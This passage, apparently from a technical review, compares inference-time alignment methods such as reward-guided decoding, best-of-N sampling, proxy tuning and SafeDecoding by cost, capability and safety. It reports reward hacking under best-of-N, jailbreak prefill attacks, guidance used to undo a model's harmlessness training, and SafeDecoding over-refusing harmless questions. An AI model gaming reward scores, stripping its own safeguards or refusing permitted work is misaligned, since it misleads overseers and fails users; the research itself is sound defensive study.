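Rashid and colleagues report in an appendix that training with DPO for summaries took 150 minutes on one Nvidia A40 graphics processor (GPU), while training FaRMA's reward model took 70 minutes on four. FaRMA added three minutes to the time for 100 summaries, or 0.03 minutes each. In clock time, its slower generation therefore cancels the time saved in training after $(150 - 70)/0.03$, or about 2,700, summaries. The generation times are in whole minutes, so the true figure could be from 2,000 to 4,000, which a busy summarising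 service would pass in a day.

| Task | DPO training | FaRMA training | Extra time per answer | Break-even in clock time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 150 min, one A40 | 70 min, four A40s | 1.8 s | About 2,700 answers |
| HH dialogue | 152 min, one A40 | 110 min, four A40s | 3.6 s | 700 answers |
| UltraFeedback | 223 min, one A100 | 89 min, four A100s | 7.2 s | About 1,100 answers |

Clock time understates the compute used to train FaRMA, because the training ran on four GPUs at once. For summarization, DPO took 150 GPU-minutes to train and FaRMA's reward model took 280. DPO's training used fewer GPU-minutes on all three tasks. The paper describes DPO and PPO as more expensive to train, but for DPO its figures support this only in clock time.

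The DPO runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and needs less memory than training the whole model. Full DPO training would cost more, but it would have to cost nearly twice as much for FaRMA to start out cheaper on summaries. A developer who downloads a free reward model for ARGS and runs it on a single GPU spends nothing on training, but the total cost exceeds DPO's after about 500 summaries. If FaRMA's reward model were also free, its total cost would exceed DPO's after about 5,000.

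Memory can matter more than either kind of time. During training, DPO normally needs a copy of the original model alongside the one being trained, and PPO needs two more models. A hobbyist whose computer cannot hold them may have to use guidance, however many answers they want. But a guided system must keep a reward model in memory whenever it is in use.

### One frozen model for many preferences

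This arithmetic assumes a single, fixed set of preferences. Huang, Sengupta and colleagues (2024) object in *DeAL* that preferences differ between users and change over time. With guidance, a developer can keep one frozen model and change only the reward. DeAL tries several next tokens, lets the model continue each one for a while, and scores the continuations. This avoids judging very short fragments but takes a lot of computation. In one task, with ten candidates at each step and 32 tokens of continuation for each, choosing a single token could take about 320 extra runs of the model. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the method slows decoding and leave the problem for future work.

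Two small reward models, one trained to recognise harmless answers and the other to recognise helpful ones, were combined in different proportions to guide MPT-7B-instruct. People judged its answers to malicious questions from the HarmfulQ dataset and to ordinary requests from the HH dataset.

| Reward | Harmless answers, HarmfulQ | Helpful answers, HH |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 43% | 33% |
| Harmlessness only | 100% | 23% |
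| 75% harmlessness, 25% helpfulness | 100% | 34% |
| Half and half | 77% | 48% |
| Helpfulness only | 20% | 77% |
| One reward model trained on both | 100% | 67% |

Changing the weights adjusts the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness without any training. But guiding the model for harmlessness alone made it less helpful than it was with no guidance, and the reward model trained on both goals did better than any mixture that favoured harmlessness. A developer who knows the desired balance in advance can get a better result by training for it, even if they train only the reward model.

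A comparison of DeAL and RLHF on a smaller model, Dolly-v2-3B, used a reward model trained on both harmlessness and helpfulness for each method. RLHF produced 80% harmless and 70% helpful answers, while DeAL produced 83% and 53%. Combining them gave 93% and 70%, so adding DeAL to the RLHF-trained model made its answers harmless more often without reducing helpfulness.

Reward guidance can save compute when new preferences are just different balances between the same goals. Suppose a company wants ten balances between two goals. Ten DPO runs would use 1,500 GPU-minutes if each took as much compute as the TL;DR run, while training two FaRMA reward models would use 560. If each reward model added 1.8 seconds to an answer, guidance would use less compute overall for about the first 15,700 answers, or nearly 1,600 per balance. That could suit a service whose users each want something different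 and ask few questions. If every new preference needs its own data and reward model, guidance has no such advantage, because training a FaRMA reward model takes more GPU-minutes than a DPO run.

Some preferences need no reward model because a simple program can check them. Huang and colleagues, for example, asked for summaries of news articles in ten words or fewer. With an instruction alone, Falcon-7B-instruct kept to the limit 16% of the time. Adding guidance raised this to 73%, while the share of factually faithful summaries fell from 79% to 72%, a difference that was not statistically significant. With guidance but no instruction, only 44% of the summaries met the limit and only 48% were faithful. Guidance chooses among the model's likely next words, and without the instruction, those words rarely lead to a good short summary.

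The same flexibility is a security risk. Huang and colleagues also used guidance to undo a Dolly model's harmlessness training, and succeeded in all four examples they tried. A company that lets its customers supply their own rewards would have to prevent this.

### Speed and capability in newer methods

Later work has reduced the overhead or tried to get better results from it, but has rarely measured both speed and general capability. *STARS* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) checks an answer every 15 or 30 tokens and has the model rewrite segments that score badly. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) presents AdaSearch, which draws more of its samples at the start of an answer, and AdaBeam, which applies the idea to a search that keeps several partial answers at once. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (GGRO) uses the reward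 model to propose new words as well as to judge them. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) guides a model already trained with DPO.

| Method | Speed compared with no guidance | General capability | Trained model in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| STARS | 7–12% fewer tokens per second | Not tested | DPO |
| AdaSearch and AdaBeam | No times, only sampling budgets | Mathematics, but as a target | DPO and supervised fine-tuning (AdaSearch) |
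| GGRO | Times for guided methods only | Science and general knowledge | None |
| Alignment-Aware Decoding | About half as fast on one GPU | Not tested | DPO |

STARS has the smallest overhead. Companies usually process many requests together, and when CARDS ends their segments at different points, the requests that finish early have to wait for the one with the longest segment. STARS uses fixed intervals, so all the requests reach the check at the same time. In a test with 64 simultaneous requests, the unguided model produced 210 tokens per second, CARDS 120.5 and STARS 185 to 195.

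In that test, however, STARS won only about 51% of comparisons with the unguided model, where 50% would mean no improvement. With 300 prompts, a difference that small could easily be chance. In a separate table, STARS won or tied 60.2% of comparisons using Llama-7B, ahead of DPO at 56.4% and ARGS at 54.8%. Quamar and colleagues do not explain the gap between the two results, so it is unclear how much slower STARS runs when it achieves the larger gain.

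AdaSearch draws more samples for the early segments of an answer because choices there matter most. On 50 prompts, the variation in reward between alternative versions of a segment fell by more than 75% from the first segment to the fourth. With twelve samples for four segments, AdaSearch might divide them 6, 3, 2 and 1 instead of 3 each. In the tree-search version, AdaBeam, uneven allocation raised Llama-3.1-8B's win rate over the unguided model from 78.5% to 82.2%. AdaSearch also beat DPO on both models tested, but the main experiments gave it a budget equal to generating 30 complete answers. Quamar and colleagues do not report how long that takes.

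For mathematics, AdaSearch used a reward model trained to spot errors in reasoning. Three of the eight language models still won fewer than half of their comparisons with their unguided versions. The researchers suspect that current reward models cannot reliably score long chains of reasoning. Even a better result would be weak evidence about the alignment tax, because the experiment did not measure how guidance for harmlessness affects mathematical performance.

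Alignment-Aware Decoding still requires DPO training and adds computation at inference. It runs a DPO-trained model alongside the version from before DPO. Among the tokens that are plausible under the trained model, it picks the one whose probability DPO increased by the largest factor. This rule puts more weight on reward and less on closeness to the original model than ordinary DPO does. People preferred the results to ordinary DPO answers in 58.7% of comparisons. Berdoz and colleagues do not report a test of unrelated abilities, which would be especially useful because the method puts so much weight on reward.

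They do show how a developer could eventually switch off the guidance and so remove its overhead. They used the method to write preferred answers for another round of DPO, after which a model that had started with a tenth of the preference data came close to one trained on all of it. On two further datasets, a second round made the results worse.

GGRO provides the best evidence on capability. When the language model is uncertain about the next token, GGRO calculates which token would most increase the reward, inserts it and lets the model continue. It repeats this up to eight times and keeps the best segment. The experiments used two instruction-tuned Llama models, with 8 billion and 3 billion parameters, each with a reward model of the same size. The attacks started the model's answer to a harmful request with "Sure, I can help with that".

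| Method | MMLU-Pro, 8B | MMLU-Pro, 3B | Successful attacks, 8B | Successful attacks, 3B | Minutes for 100 MMLU-Pro questions, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 44.1% | 39.5% | 54.0% | 67.8% | Not reported |
| ARGS | 51.4% | 37.3% | 43.1% | 64.8% | 1,455 |
| CARDS | 50.3% | 40.1% | 35.6% | 60.5% | 528 |
| GGRO | 54.0% | 44.6% | 26.2% | 59.4% | 367 |

On the larger model, every method in the table improved knowledge and resistance to attack and reduced refusals of harmless requests, compared with the unguided model. Part of the gain in knowledge probably comes from the reward model's own ability to recognise a good answer. On the smaller model, which had a weaker reward model, ARGS lowered the MMLU-Pro score by 2.2 points, about five of the 210 questions, but raised the score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 80% to 84%.

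GGRO's best results on safety and knowledge come from different settings, with the MMLU-Pro setting intervening less readily than the safety setting. When the researchers used the MMLU-Pro setting on 100 harmful requests, 38% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 26% at the safety setting. A company that cannot tell in advance which requests are attacks would have to choose one setting for everything. ARGS used the same weight in both tests, so a single system achieved its gains on the larger model. However, that system took more than 14 minutes to answer each MMLU-Pro question.

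## Choosing the best of many samples

Best-of-N sampling generates N complete answers and keeps the one that scores highest, so it doesn't have to estimate the value of an unfinished answer. Each request requires N generations and N scorings. A company with enough GPUs can generate the answers in parallel, so the user waits little longer than for a single answer, but this doesn't reduce the total computation.

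The benefit of each extra sample shrinks quickly. If no two answers get the same score, the best of N outscores one further answer from the frozen model with probability N/(N + 1), which is 80% for N = 4, 94% for N = 16 and 98% for N = 64. The KL divergence from the frozen model is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 0.6 for N = 4 and only 5.9 for N = 1,000, so moving far from the frozen model takes a very large number of samples. *AdaBoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2026) cites earlier work suggesting that best-of-N may need as many as 10,000 samples to compete with trained models.

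### Coverage and reward error

A higher score is only useful if it means a better answer. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, a different group from the one behind DeAL, analysed how far best-of-N can fall short when the reward model makes mistakes. Let $r^*(x,y)$ be the true quality of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, between 0 and $R_{\max}$, and let $r(x,y)$ be the reward model's score. Let $q$ be some better system that the developer would like to match. Two quantities matter:

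$$C = \sum_y q(y|x)\,\frac{q(y|x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}, \qquad \varepsilon^2 = \sum_y p_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\big(r(x,y) - r^*(x,y)\big)^2.$$

$C$ measures base-model coverage, and a low value means good coverage. If $q$ gives only good answers, in the same proportions as the frozen model does, $C$ is one divided by the frozen model's probability of giving a good answer, so a model that answers well 10% of the time has $C = 10$. The reward error $\varepsilon$ is the typical size of the reward model's mistakes on the frozen model's answers.

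Regret is the average true quality of $q$'s answers minus that of the answers best-of-N returns. Leaving out a constant factor, Huang and colleagues prove that, once N is large enough compared with $C$, the regret is at most

$$\frac{R_{\max}\, C \log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}.$$

The first term reflects the risk that none of the N answers is good, and it shrinks as N grows. The second reflects the risk of choosing an answer that the reward model overrates, and it grows with N. With the constant set to 1, $R_{\max} = 1$, $C = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound looks like this:

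| N | Too few good answers | Overrated answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 440 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

The bound is lowest near N = 440. By N = 10,000 it is too high to guarantee anything, because quality only runs from 0 to 1. With worse coverage, there may be no N at which the bound is useful. For example, if the frozen model answers well once in a thousand tries, the lowest value of the bound is about 1.5.

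Suppose a reward model is almost perfect, but one answer in every 10,000 is worthless and gets the top score. Its error is then $\varepsilon = \sqrt{0.0001 \times 1^2} = 0.01$, as in the table. A batch of 100 answers contains a worthless one about 1% of the time, a batch of 440 about 4% and a batch of 10,000 about 63%. Whenever one appears, best-of-N returns it. With large batches, a small average error can therefore make most of the returned answers worthless, because best-of-N picks the rare answers whose scores are far too high.

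A better selection rule can reduce this risk but cannot remove it. Huang and colleagues prove that for any method and any $C$ of at least 16, there are cases where the regret is at least $\frac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, however many samples the method draws. Different versions of the true quality can fit the same scores equally well, so a method that uses only the scores cannot identify the right one. Lowering this limit requires a more accurate reward model or a frozen model that gives good answers more often, and getting either usually requires training.

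### Accuracy that rises and then falls

Huang and colleagues tested best-of-N on GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics problems. They generated about 20,000 answers to each problem, drew random batches of different sizes from them and checked whether the highest-scoring answer in each batch was correct. With a small reward model from the OpenAssistant project (OASST), accuracy rose at first, then fell as the batches grew, while the average score kept rising.

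They also tried an alternative called inference-time pessimism. With up to 8,192 samples per problem, accuracy changed by the following percentages relative to the frozen model:

| Frozen model | Selection | OASST | Gemma reward model | Llama reward model | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | Best-of-N | −5.6% | +4.1% | +12.1% | +13.1% |
| Phi-3-Mini | Pessimism | +0.9% | +5.6% | +12.0% | +12.4% |
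| Mistral-7B | Best-of-N | −12.1% | +22.5% | +58.3% | +63.7% |
| Mistral-7B | Pessimism | +4.2% | +25.4% | +57.3% | +53.2% |

The OASST results show a capability loss without any change to the model's weights. Choosing from 8,192 answers gave worse arithmetic than generating just one. The other three reward models, which are larger, improved accuracy even at this N, and some pairs of models showed no decline at any N.

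Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, studied when decline is inevitable. Rank all of the frozen model's possible answers by score and let $u$ be an answer's position, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Let $r^*(u)$ be the true quality at that position. The position of the best of N answers has density $N u^{N-1}$, so the average true quality is

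$$f(N) = \int_0^1 r^*(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du = r^*(1) - \int_0^1 \frac{dr^*}{du}\, u^N\, du.$$

As N grows, $u^N$ shrinks towards zero except where $u$ is close to 1, so eventually only the highest-scoring answers matter. Once N is large enough, more sampling must therefore make the answers worse if true quality falls as the score approaches its maximum, and better if it rises.

Khalaf and colleagues also state that average quality can change direction at most once as N grows, but this is not true in general. Suppose answers in the bottom half of the ranking are bad, the next 49% are good, the next 0.99% are bad and the top 0.01% are good. Best-of-N then returns a good answer 92% of the time with 5 samples, 6% with 500 and 63% with 10,000. The proof applies a theorem about a fixed function to one that changes with N. The statement holds when true quality changes direction at most once along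 the ranking.

The distinction matters because HedgeTune, the paper's method for finding the best N, looks for a single peak. HedgeTune also needs true quality scores for a sample of answers, for instance from a stronger model that would be too expensive to use on every request. The paper's more realistic experiments used very small reward models trained on labels, a quarter of which were wrong. In some runs quality rose and then fell, but in others the scores conflicted with true quality from the start, and it was best not to select at all.

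### Pessimism and caution

Best-of-N uses a single number, N, to control both how widely it searches and how far it trusts the reward model. Inference-time pessimism separates the two. It aims for this distribution:

$$p(y|x) = p_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\max\!\left(0, \frac{r(x,y) - t}{\beta}\right)$$

The program draws N answers and uses their scores to find the cutoff $t$ that makes the probabilities add up to one. It then goes through the answers, accepting each with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the cutoff, and returns the first one it accepts. Above the cutoff, an answer's probability grows linearly with its score, whereas under the KL-regularised optimum it grows exponentially. No answer can become more than about $R_{\max}/\beta$ times as likely as before.

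With the numbers used earlier, the best $\beta$ is about 0.003. The program would then return the worthless answer that appears once in 10,000 tries at most about 3% of the time, however many samples it draws. With constants set to 1, the bound on regret falls from 0.31 to just under 0.1, but reaching that bound takes about 3,300 samples instead of 440.

In practice, pessimism mostly protects against losses. It prevented the losses with OASST, but with ArmoRM it reduced Mistral-7B's improvement by about ten points. The comparison also favours pessimism, since Huang and colleagues used the best value of $\beta$ for each case but left N fixed at 8,192. With a well-chosen N, best-of-N performed about as well. They attribute this to the tasks, where answers are either right or wrong, and expect pessimism to have a larger advantage where quality varies by degrees, such as in mathematical proofs.

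Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider this kind of pessimism too conservative because it restrains all unusual answers alike. Their method, caution, lowers the scores of individual answers that look unfamiliar. They train a small predictor network to reproduce the reward model's internal activations on ordinary answers from the language model. The predictor makes larger errors on unfamiliar answers, and caution subtracts a multiple of the squared error from each answer's score. This requires two extra passes through parts of these networks for each answer, which together take about as much compute as scoring it again.

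The experiments used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with the OASST reward model and up to 512 samples. The predictor was trained only on GSM8K problems, so the other two tests, MATH-500 (harder mathematics) and BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning problems), show how well it works on unfamiliar tasks.

| Selection by | GSM8K, best N | GSM8K, N = 512 | MATH-500, N = 512 | BIG-Bench Hard, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
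| Reward alone | 79.3% | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward and caution | 82.6% | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Caution alone | 81.3% | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

Caution removed most of the decline on GSM8K. On the two unfamiliar tests, ignoring the reward model, which was supposed to judge quality, worked better than combining it with caution.

The reward model ranked a long, confident solution to a problem about laundry first out of 1,000, even though the solution halved the wrong person's share. With caution, that solution fell to 996th, while a short, correct solution to another problem rose from 976th to first. The short solution also followed the required format and the long one did not, so part of the improvement may come from formatting rather than arithmetic. Caution could also cause coverage loss, because an unusual answer is sometimes the one a user needs. Yu and colleagues tested only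 reasoning tasks; they expect similar results for safety but did not measure them.

### Cheaper samples

Extra samples help some prompts more than others. AdaBoN divides most of its sampling budget evenly among a small batch of prompts, then uses the scores of those samples to estimate where more would raise the best score most. In the main experiments, each batch had five prompts and a budget of 600 samples. AdaBoN generated 90 samples per prompt and allocated the remaining 150 according to its estimates. Computing this allocation took less than a fifth of a second.

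Across twelve pairs of language and reward models, AdaBoN's median win rate against an even split of the budget was between 54% and 62%. Raman and colleagues also report that it performed comparably to even splits with budgets 20% larger. The real saving is probably smaller, because their measure adds up the chances of at least matching an even split at each possible budget. For a single prompt, an even split with a budget of 120 would score about 130 on this measure.

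Both results are based only on the reward model's own scores. AdaBoN draws extra samples for prompts where the score still seems likely to rise. These may include prompts where the reward model is easiest to fool, but the experiments could not detect this.

Another way to save computation is to have a smaller model do most of the writing. *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs* (Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis, 2025) applies this to mathematics and science problems, one reasoning step at a time. A small draft model proposes several versions of the next step, and the large model calculates in a single pass how likely it would have been to write each one. The program combines this likelihood with the reward to score each version, then picks one at random, strongly favouring high scores. If the chosen version scores below a threshold, the program discards it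 and the large model writes new versions.

With 16 versions per step, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model took about 45 seconds per problem on its own and about 33 with a 1.7-billion-parameter draft model. The program accepted more than 90% of the draft model's steps, and accuracy fell by about 3% in relative terms. The largest time saving was 28%, with four versions per step. The 7-billion-parameter reward model used a large part of the remaining time. Geuter and colleagues reduced the waiting time partly by using more hardware, since each model ran on its own GPU and the system needed three GPUs where ordinary sampling with the large model needed two.

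### Selecting for safety

A single score can hide a trade-off between helpfulness and harm. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, use a second model to estimate how harmful each answer is. Their method, LARA, picks the answer with the highest value of

$$r(x,y) - \lambda\, c(x,y),$$

where $c$ is the estimated harm and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. The developer chooses a limit on average harm, and LARA finds the smallest $\lambda$ that should meet it. Average harm can only fall as $\lambda$ rises, so a simple binary search works. To calibrate $\lambda$, Chittepu and colleagues generated 20 answers to each of 2,000 prompts. After that, every request takes N generations and two scorings per answer.

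They applied this to a version of Llama-3.2-3B trained to follow instructions but without preference training, drawing 20 samples per prompt. Lower numbers mean less harm.

| Limit on average harm | Weight on harm, λ | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | None works | – |

The weight rises steeply as the limit approaches what the frozen model can achieve, and at −4.5 helpfulness hardly affects which answer is chosen. No weight can meet a limit of −5, because the frozen model too rarely writes answers that are harmless enough. Training can go further because it can teach a model to write answers it would almost never have written before.

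Safe RLHF, a training method that uses the same kind of limit, balanced helpfulness and harmlessness best in the comparison. According to separate reward and harm models, best-of-N with LARA was more helpful than SafeDPO, another training method, and about as harmless. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, LARA and SafeDPO performed similarly, but changing $\lambda$ made almost no difference to best-of-N. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge tending to rate helpful answers as harmless too, with a correlation of 0.73 between its two ratings. The improvement may also be partly specific to the reward and harm models used to measure it. These models come from the same research group as the dataset used to train LARA's scoring models, so the two sets of models could share some mistakes.

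The limit applies to the average, so a system can meet it and still occasionally give a very harmful answer. A pharmacy's AI assistant could give a dangerous reply about overdoses and stay within the limit because its many replies about opening hours were harmless. A hard limit would reject every answer above some level of harm, and the assistant would need a fallback reply for when all N answers failed.

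### Moving the cost back into training

A developer satisfied with the answers best-of-N selects can train a model to write such answers directly. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) describes one way to do this. For each training prompt, the original model writes several answers. The new model learns to imitate the highest-scoring one and to favour it over the lowest-scoring one by the margin that best-of-N would produce. After training, each request takes one generation and no scoring.

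Suppose a company trains its model to imitate best-of-8, using 10,000 prompts. Generating the training data takes 80,000 answers. Best-of-8 needs seven extra answers per request, so the trained model makes up for those 80,000 after about 11,400 requests, or somewhat more once the computation for training is included. A busy service would save a lot of computation. But training changes the weights, so the model can forget unrelated abilities, and it also learns to imitate any overrated answers that were selected. Gui and colleagues report high win rates with little change in answer length, which they used as a sign of unintended side effects, but length is a weak substitute for tests of knowledge or reasoning.

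Training can also prepare a model for repeated sampling at inference time. Suppose one model always writes answers worth 6 points, while another writes answers worth 10 or 0 with equal probability. With a single sample, the consistent model does better, scoring 6 against an average of 5. With best-of-4 and an accurate reward model, the inconsistent model averages 9.4, because all four answers score 0 only one time in sixteen. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) shows that the usual KL-regularised training can account for this if the developer first transforms the reward to suit the sampling method. It also considers an attacker who asks the same harmful question many times and keeps the worst answer. The consistent model is safer against that attacker, so the developer has to decide which kind of repeated sampling to prepare for.

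Inference-time methods can also make training itself cheaper. Developers often train several models to find a good value of $\beta$, the penalty for moving away from the frozen model. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, train one model and imitate the others by mixing its probabilities with the original model's. If $p^*_\beta$ is the optimum for one penalty, then for any positive $m$

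$$p^*_{\beta/m}(y|x) \;\propto\; p_{\text{ref}}(y|x)^{1-m}\; p^*_{\beta}(y|x)^{m}.$$

In the earlier spare-key example, setting $m = 0.5$ turns the optimum for $\beta = 1$ into the one for $\beta = 2$, which raises correct translations from 41% to 52% but doubles rude replies to 5%. Setting $m = 2$ gives the optimum for $\beta = 0.5$. A developer can compare all three optima before paying for another training run.

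The formula is exact for complete answers. In practice, the program mixes the two models' probabilities one token at a time, which only approximates the formula. Running both models for every token roughly doubles the computation during the search, but the second model is no longer needed once the developer has chosen a penalty and trained a model with it.

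## Borrowing a safety-trained model's token probabilities

Decoding-time realignment mixes a trained model with the version it was trained from. Similar arithmetic can transfer the effect of training from one model to another, so a developer could align one small model and use it to guide several others. The guided models' weights stay frozen, but the small model still has to be trained.

### Carrying the effect of training to a larger model

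Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, a different group from the one behind decoding-time realignment, wanted a large base model to behave as if it had gone through instruction training. Their method, proxy tuning, runs three models for every token: the large base model, a small base model and a trained version of the small one. The new probability of token $v$ is

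$$p(v) \;\propto\; p_{\text{large}}(v)\;\frac{p_{\text{small, trained}}(v)}{p_{\text{small, base}}(v)}.$$

If training made a token three times as likely in the small model, the program triples that token's probability in the large one, then rescales all the probabilities so they add up to one. The three models must share a vocabulary because the program compares their probabilities token by token.

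Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) derived the same formula in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*. They started from the KL-regularised optimum, where the ratio between trained and original probabilities determines the reward, apart from a constant, so two small language models can replace a reward model. They called the method emulated fine-tuning. They also blended two such ratios, one from a model trained to be helpful and one from a model trained to be harmless, to adjust the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness without retraining.

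Liu and colleagues used 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 models to guide the 70-billion-parameter base model, and compared the result with Meta's own trained version.

| Test | Base 70B | Proxy-tuned 70B | Trained 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions, win rate | 3.7% | 88.0% | 90.4% |
| Primary-school mathematics | 9.6% | 32.0% | 51.8% |
| Toxic continuations | 67.4% | 0% | 0% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 42.3% | 59.2% | 68.3% |
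| TruthfulQA, true and informative answers | 53.9% | 85.1% | 79.6% |

On average, proxy tuning closed 88% of the gap between the base model and the trained one, including about 53% on mathematics and more than 120% on TruthfulQA's open questions, which test whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Liu and colleagues suggest that guidance may preserve knowledge that direct training damages, and they mention the alignment tax as a risk of full fine-tuning. But on mathematics, Meta's training gave the large model problem-solving skills that guidance from the small models could not. A developer who relies on guidance therefore avoids some forgetting but misses some of the skills that direct training would add.

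Running three models one after another took about 1.5 times as long as running the trained 70B model alone. Mitchell and colleagues reduced the delay by having the small trained model write several tokens ahead and the other two check them all at once. On one set of questions, this raised the speed from 6.1 to 15.1 tokens per second. The trained 70B model alone ran at 9.3, although a similar shortcut could speed it up too.

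Later evidence on quality comes mostly from reward scores. Berdoz and colleagues used emulated fine-tuning as a baseline for four language models on six datasets. Its average reward was higher than ordinary DPO's in all 24 cases and higher than best-of-2's in 20, but those scores do not measure whether unrelated abilities suffered.

### Why a few tokens can be enough

Proxy tuning adjusts the base model's token probabilities throughout the answer. When Liu and colleagues applied it only to the first few tokens, the base model tended to fall back into endless repetition. Refusals are a special case because an answer's opening words mostly determine whether it is a refusal.

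*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested the Llama-2-7B base model, which had no safety training, on 330 harmful instructions. The model gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time. Making every answer start with a refusal phrase such as "I cannot" reduced that rate to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The base model had already learned from ordinary text that people who write "I cannot" seldom go on to do what they were asked.

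Safety training seems to exploit the same shortcut. Qi and colleagues found that the token probabilities of aligned and base models on harmful answers differed greatly at the first few positions and much less afterwards. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that this happens because the later words of a refusal follow so naturally from the earlier ones that a model has little left to learn from them.

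SafeDecoding takes advantage of this. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, trained a copy of the target model on refusals of 36 harmful requests to obtain a safety expert. For the first two tokens of each answer, the program looks for tokens that rank high in both models and scores them by

$$P(v) = p(v) + \alpha\,\big(p_{\text{expert}}(v) - p(v)\big), \qquad \alpha = 3.$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ would copy the expert, while $\alpha = 3$ exaggerates the differences between the expert and the original model. After two tokens, the original model continues alone.

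SafeDecoding cut the average success rate of six kinds of jailbreak from 83% to 4% on Vicuna-7B, a model with weak safety training. Each token took 7% longer on average, and the score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, fell by 1%. On the more cautious Llama-2-7b-chat, each token took 3% longer and the score fell by 5%. Pan and colleagues later found that SafeDecoding made the same Llama model refuse more than half of their harmless questions. The MT-Bench scores may not have reflected this problem because general tests contain few harmless questions that look dangerous.

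Steering only the opening also leaves the rest of the answer unprotected. In 31 of 250 responses, or about one in eight, the model first refused a harmful request and then agreed to it, though Xu and colleagues call such cases rare. They calculate their success rate by searching answers for refusal phrases, so these responses would count as safe. They also had GPT-4 rate how harmful the answers were, which guards against this mistake.

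The expert has to be compatible with the model it protects. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) measured only 4% overhead for SafeDecoding on Llama-3.1-8B, but could not test it on several Qwen and Gemma models because no compatible official experts existed. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) points out that the expert is also as large as the original model. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (2025) uses a smaller expert, but warns that its limited capacity can make ordinary answers worse. *SafeThinker* (2026) notes that if the two models rank the opening tokens very differently, the program has to search far down both lists for tokens they share, which takes time and may crowd out the words of a refusal.

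### Translating between vocabularies

AlignBeam, by Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), removes the need for a matching expert. It is meant for specialist models, such as medical or financial ones, whose extra training has often eroded their safety. A small safety-trained model (the anchor) guides the specialist (the target), even if the two come from different companies and have different vocabularies. Nearly all the experiments used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as the anchor.

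For each mixed token, the program takes the anchor's 50 most probable tokens, turns each into text and looks up that text in the target's vocabulary. If the text matches a single target token $d$, that token gets the score

$$f(d) = \alpha\,p_{\text{anchor}}(d) + (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{target}}(d).$$

The default version drops any anchor token whose text the target's vocabulary splits into several tokens. This happens to roughly 12% of the anchor's tokens when the models come from different families. The program then rescales the scores into probabilities.

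Suppose someone asks a finance model how to hide income from a tax inspector. To keep the example short, the anchor's list has four tokens here instead of 50, and $\alpha$ is the usual 0.5.

| Anchor's token | Anchor | Target | Score | Mixed probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 70% | 6% | 0.380 | 50.0% |
| Sorry | 20% | 1% | 0.105 | 13.8% |
| To | 5% | 50% | 0.275 | 36.2% |
| Unfortunately | 5% | Splits in two | Dropped | – |

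The target would have started with "To", the first word of a helpful reply. After mixing, the most likely first token is "I", as in "I cannot help with that". Mixing drops any token missing from the anchor's list, so "First" would be lost even if the target gave it 30%.

The program keeps the $K$ most probable tokens as the openings of separate candidates. With $K = 3$, the candidates here begin with "I", "To" and "Sorry". The program extends each candidate to $N$ mixed tokens, usually six, choosing the most probable token every time. The target then finishes all three by itself. The Qwen model used as the anchor also acts as the judge. It rates each answer for harm from 1 to 5, and the program returns the one with the lowest rating. Chawla and colleagues set a limit of 2.5 on that rating, but it never changes the result, because the program returns the lowest-rated answer even if every candidate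 exceeds the limit.

If decoding always picks the most probable token, the mixing weight acts rather like a switch. In the example, "I" overtakes "To" once $\alpha$ passes 0.40, and raising $\alpha$ further doesn't change the first choice. Tests with Llama-3.1-8B show a similar pattern. The refusal rate for harmful AdvBench requests rose from 41% at $\alpha = 0.1$ to 81% at 0.25 and 94% at 0.5, and was still 94% at 0.75.

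### Refusals in five models

Chawla and colleagues tested three specialist models and two general base models. AdvBench and the standard part of HarmBench contain plainly worded harmful requests, while WildJailbreak's are longer, with their purpose disguised. The table gives the share of requests refused without and with AlignBeam.

| Target | AdvBench | HarmBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
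| MedLlama-3-8B (medicine) | 40.2% → 91.7% | 16.8% → 78.4% | 14.1% → 16.2% |
| Finance-Llama3-8B | 29.6% → 94.8% | 23.4% → 79.6% | 42.7% → 33.2% |
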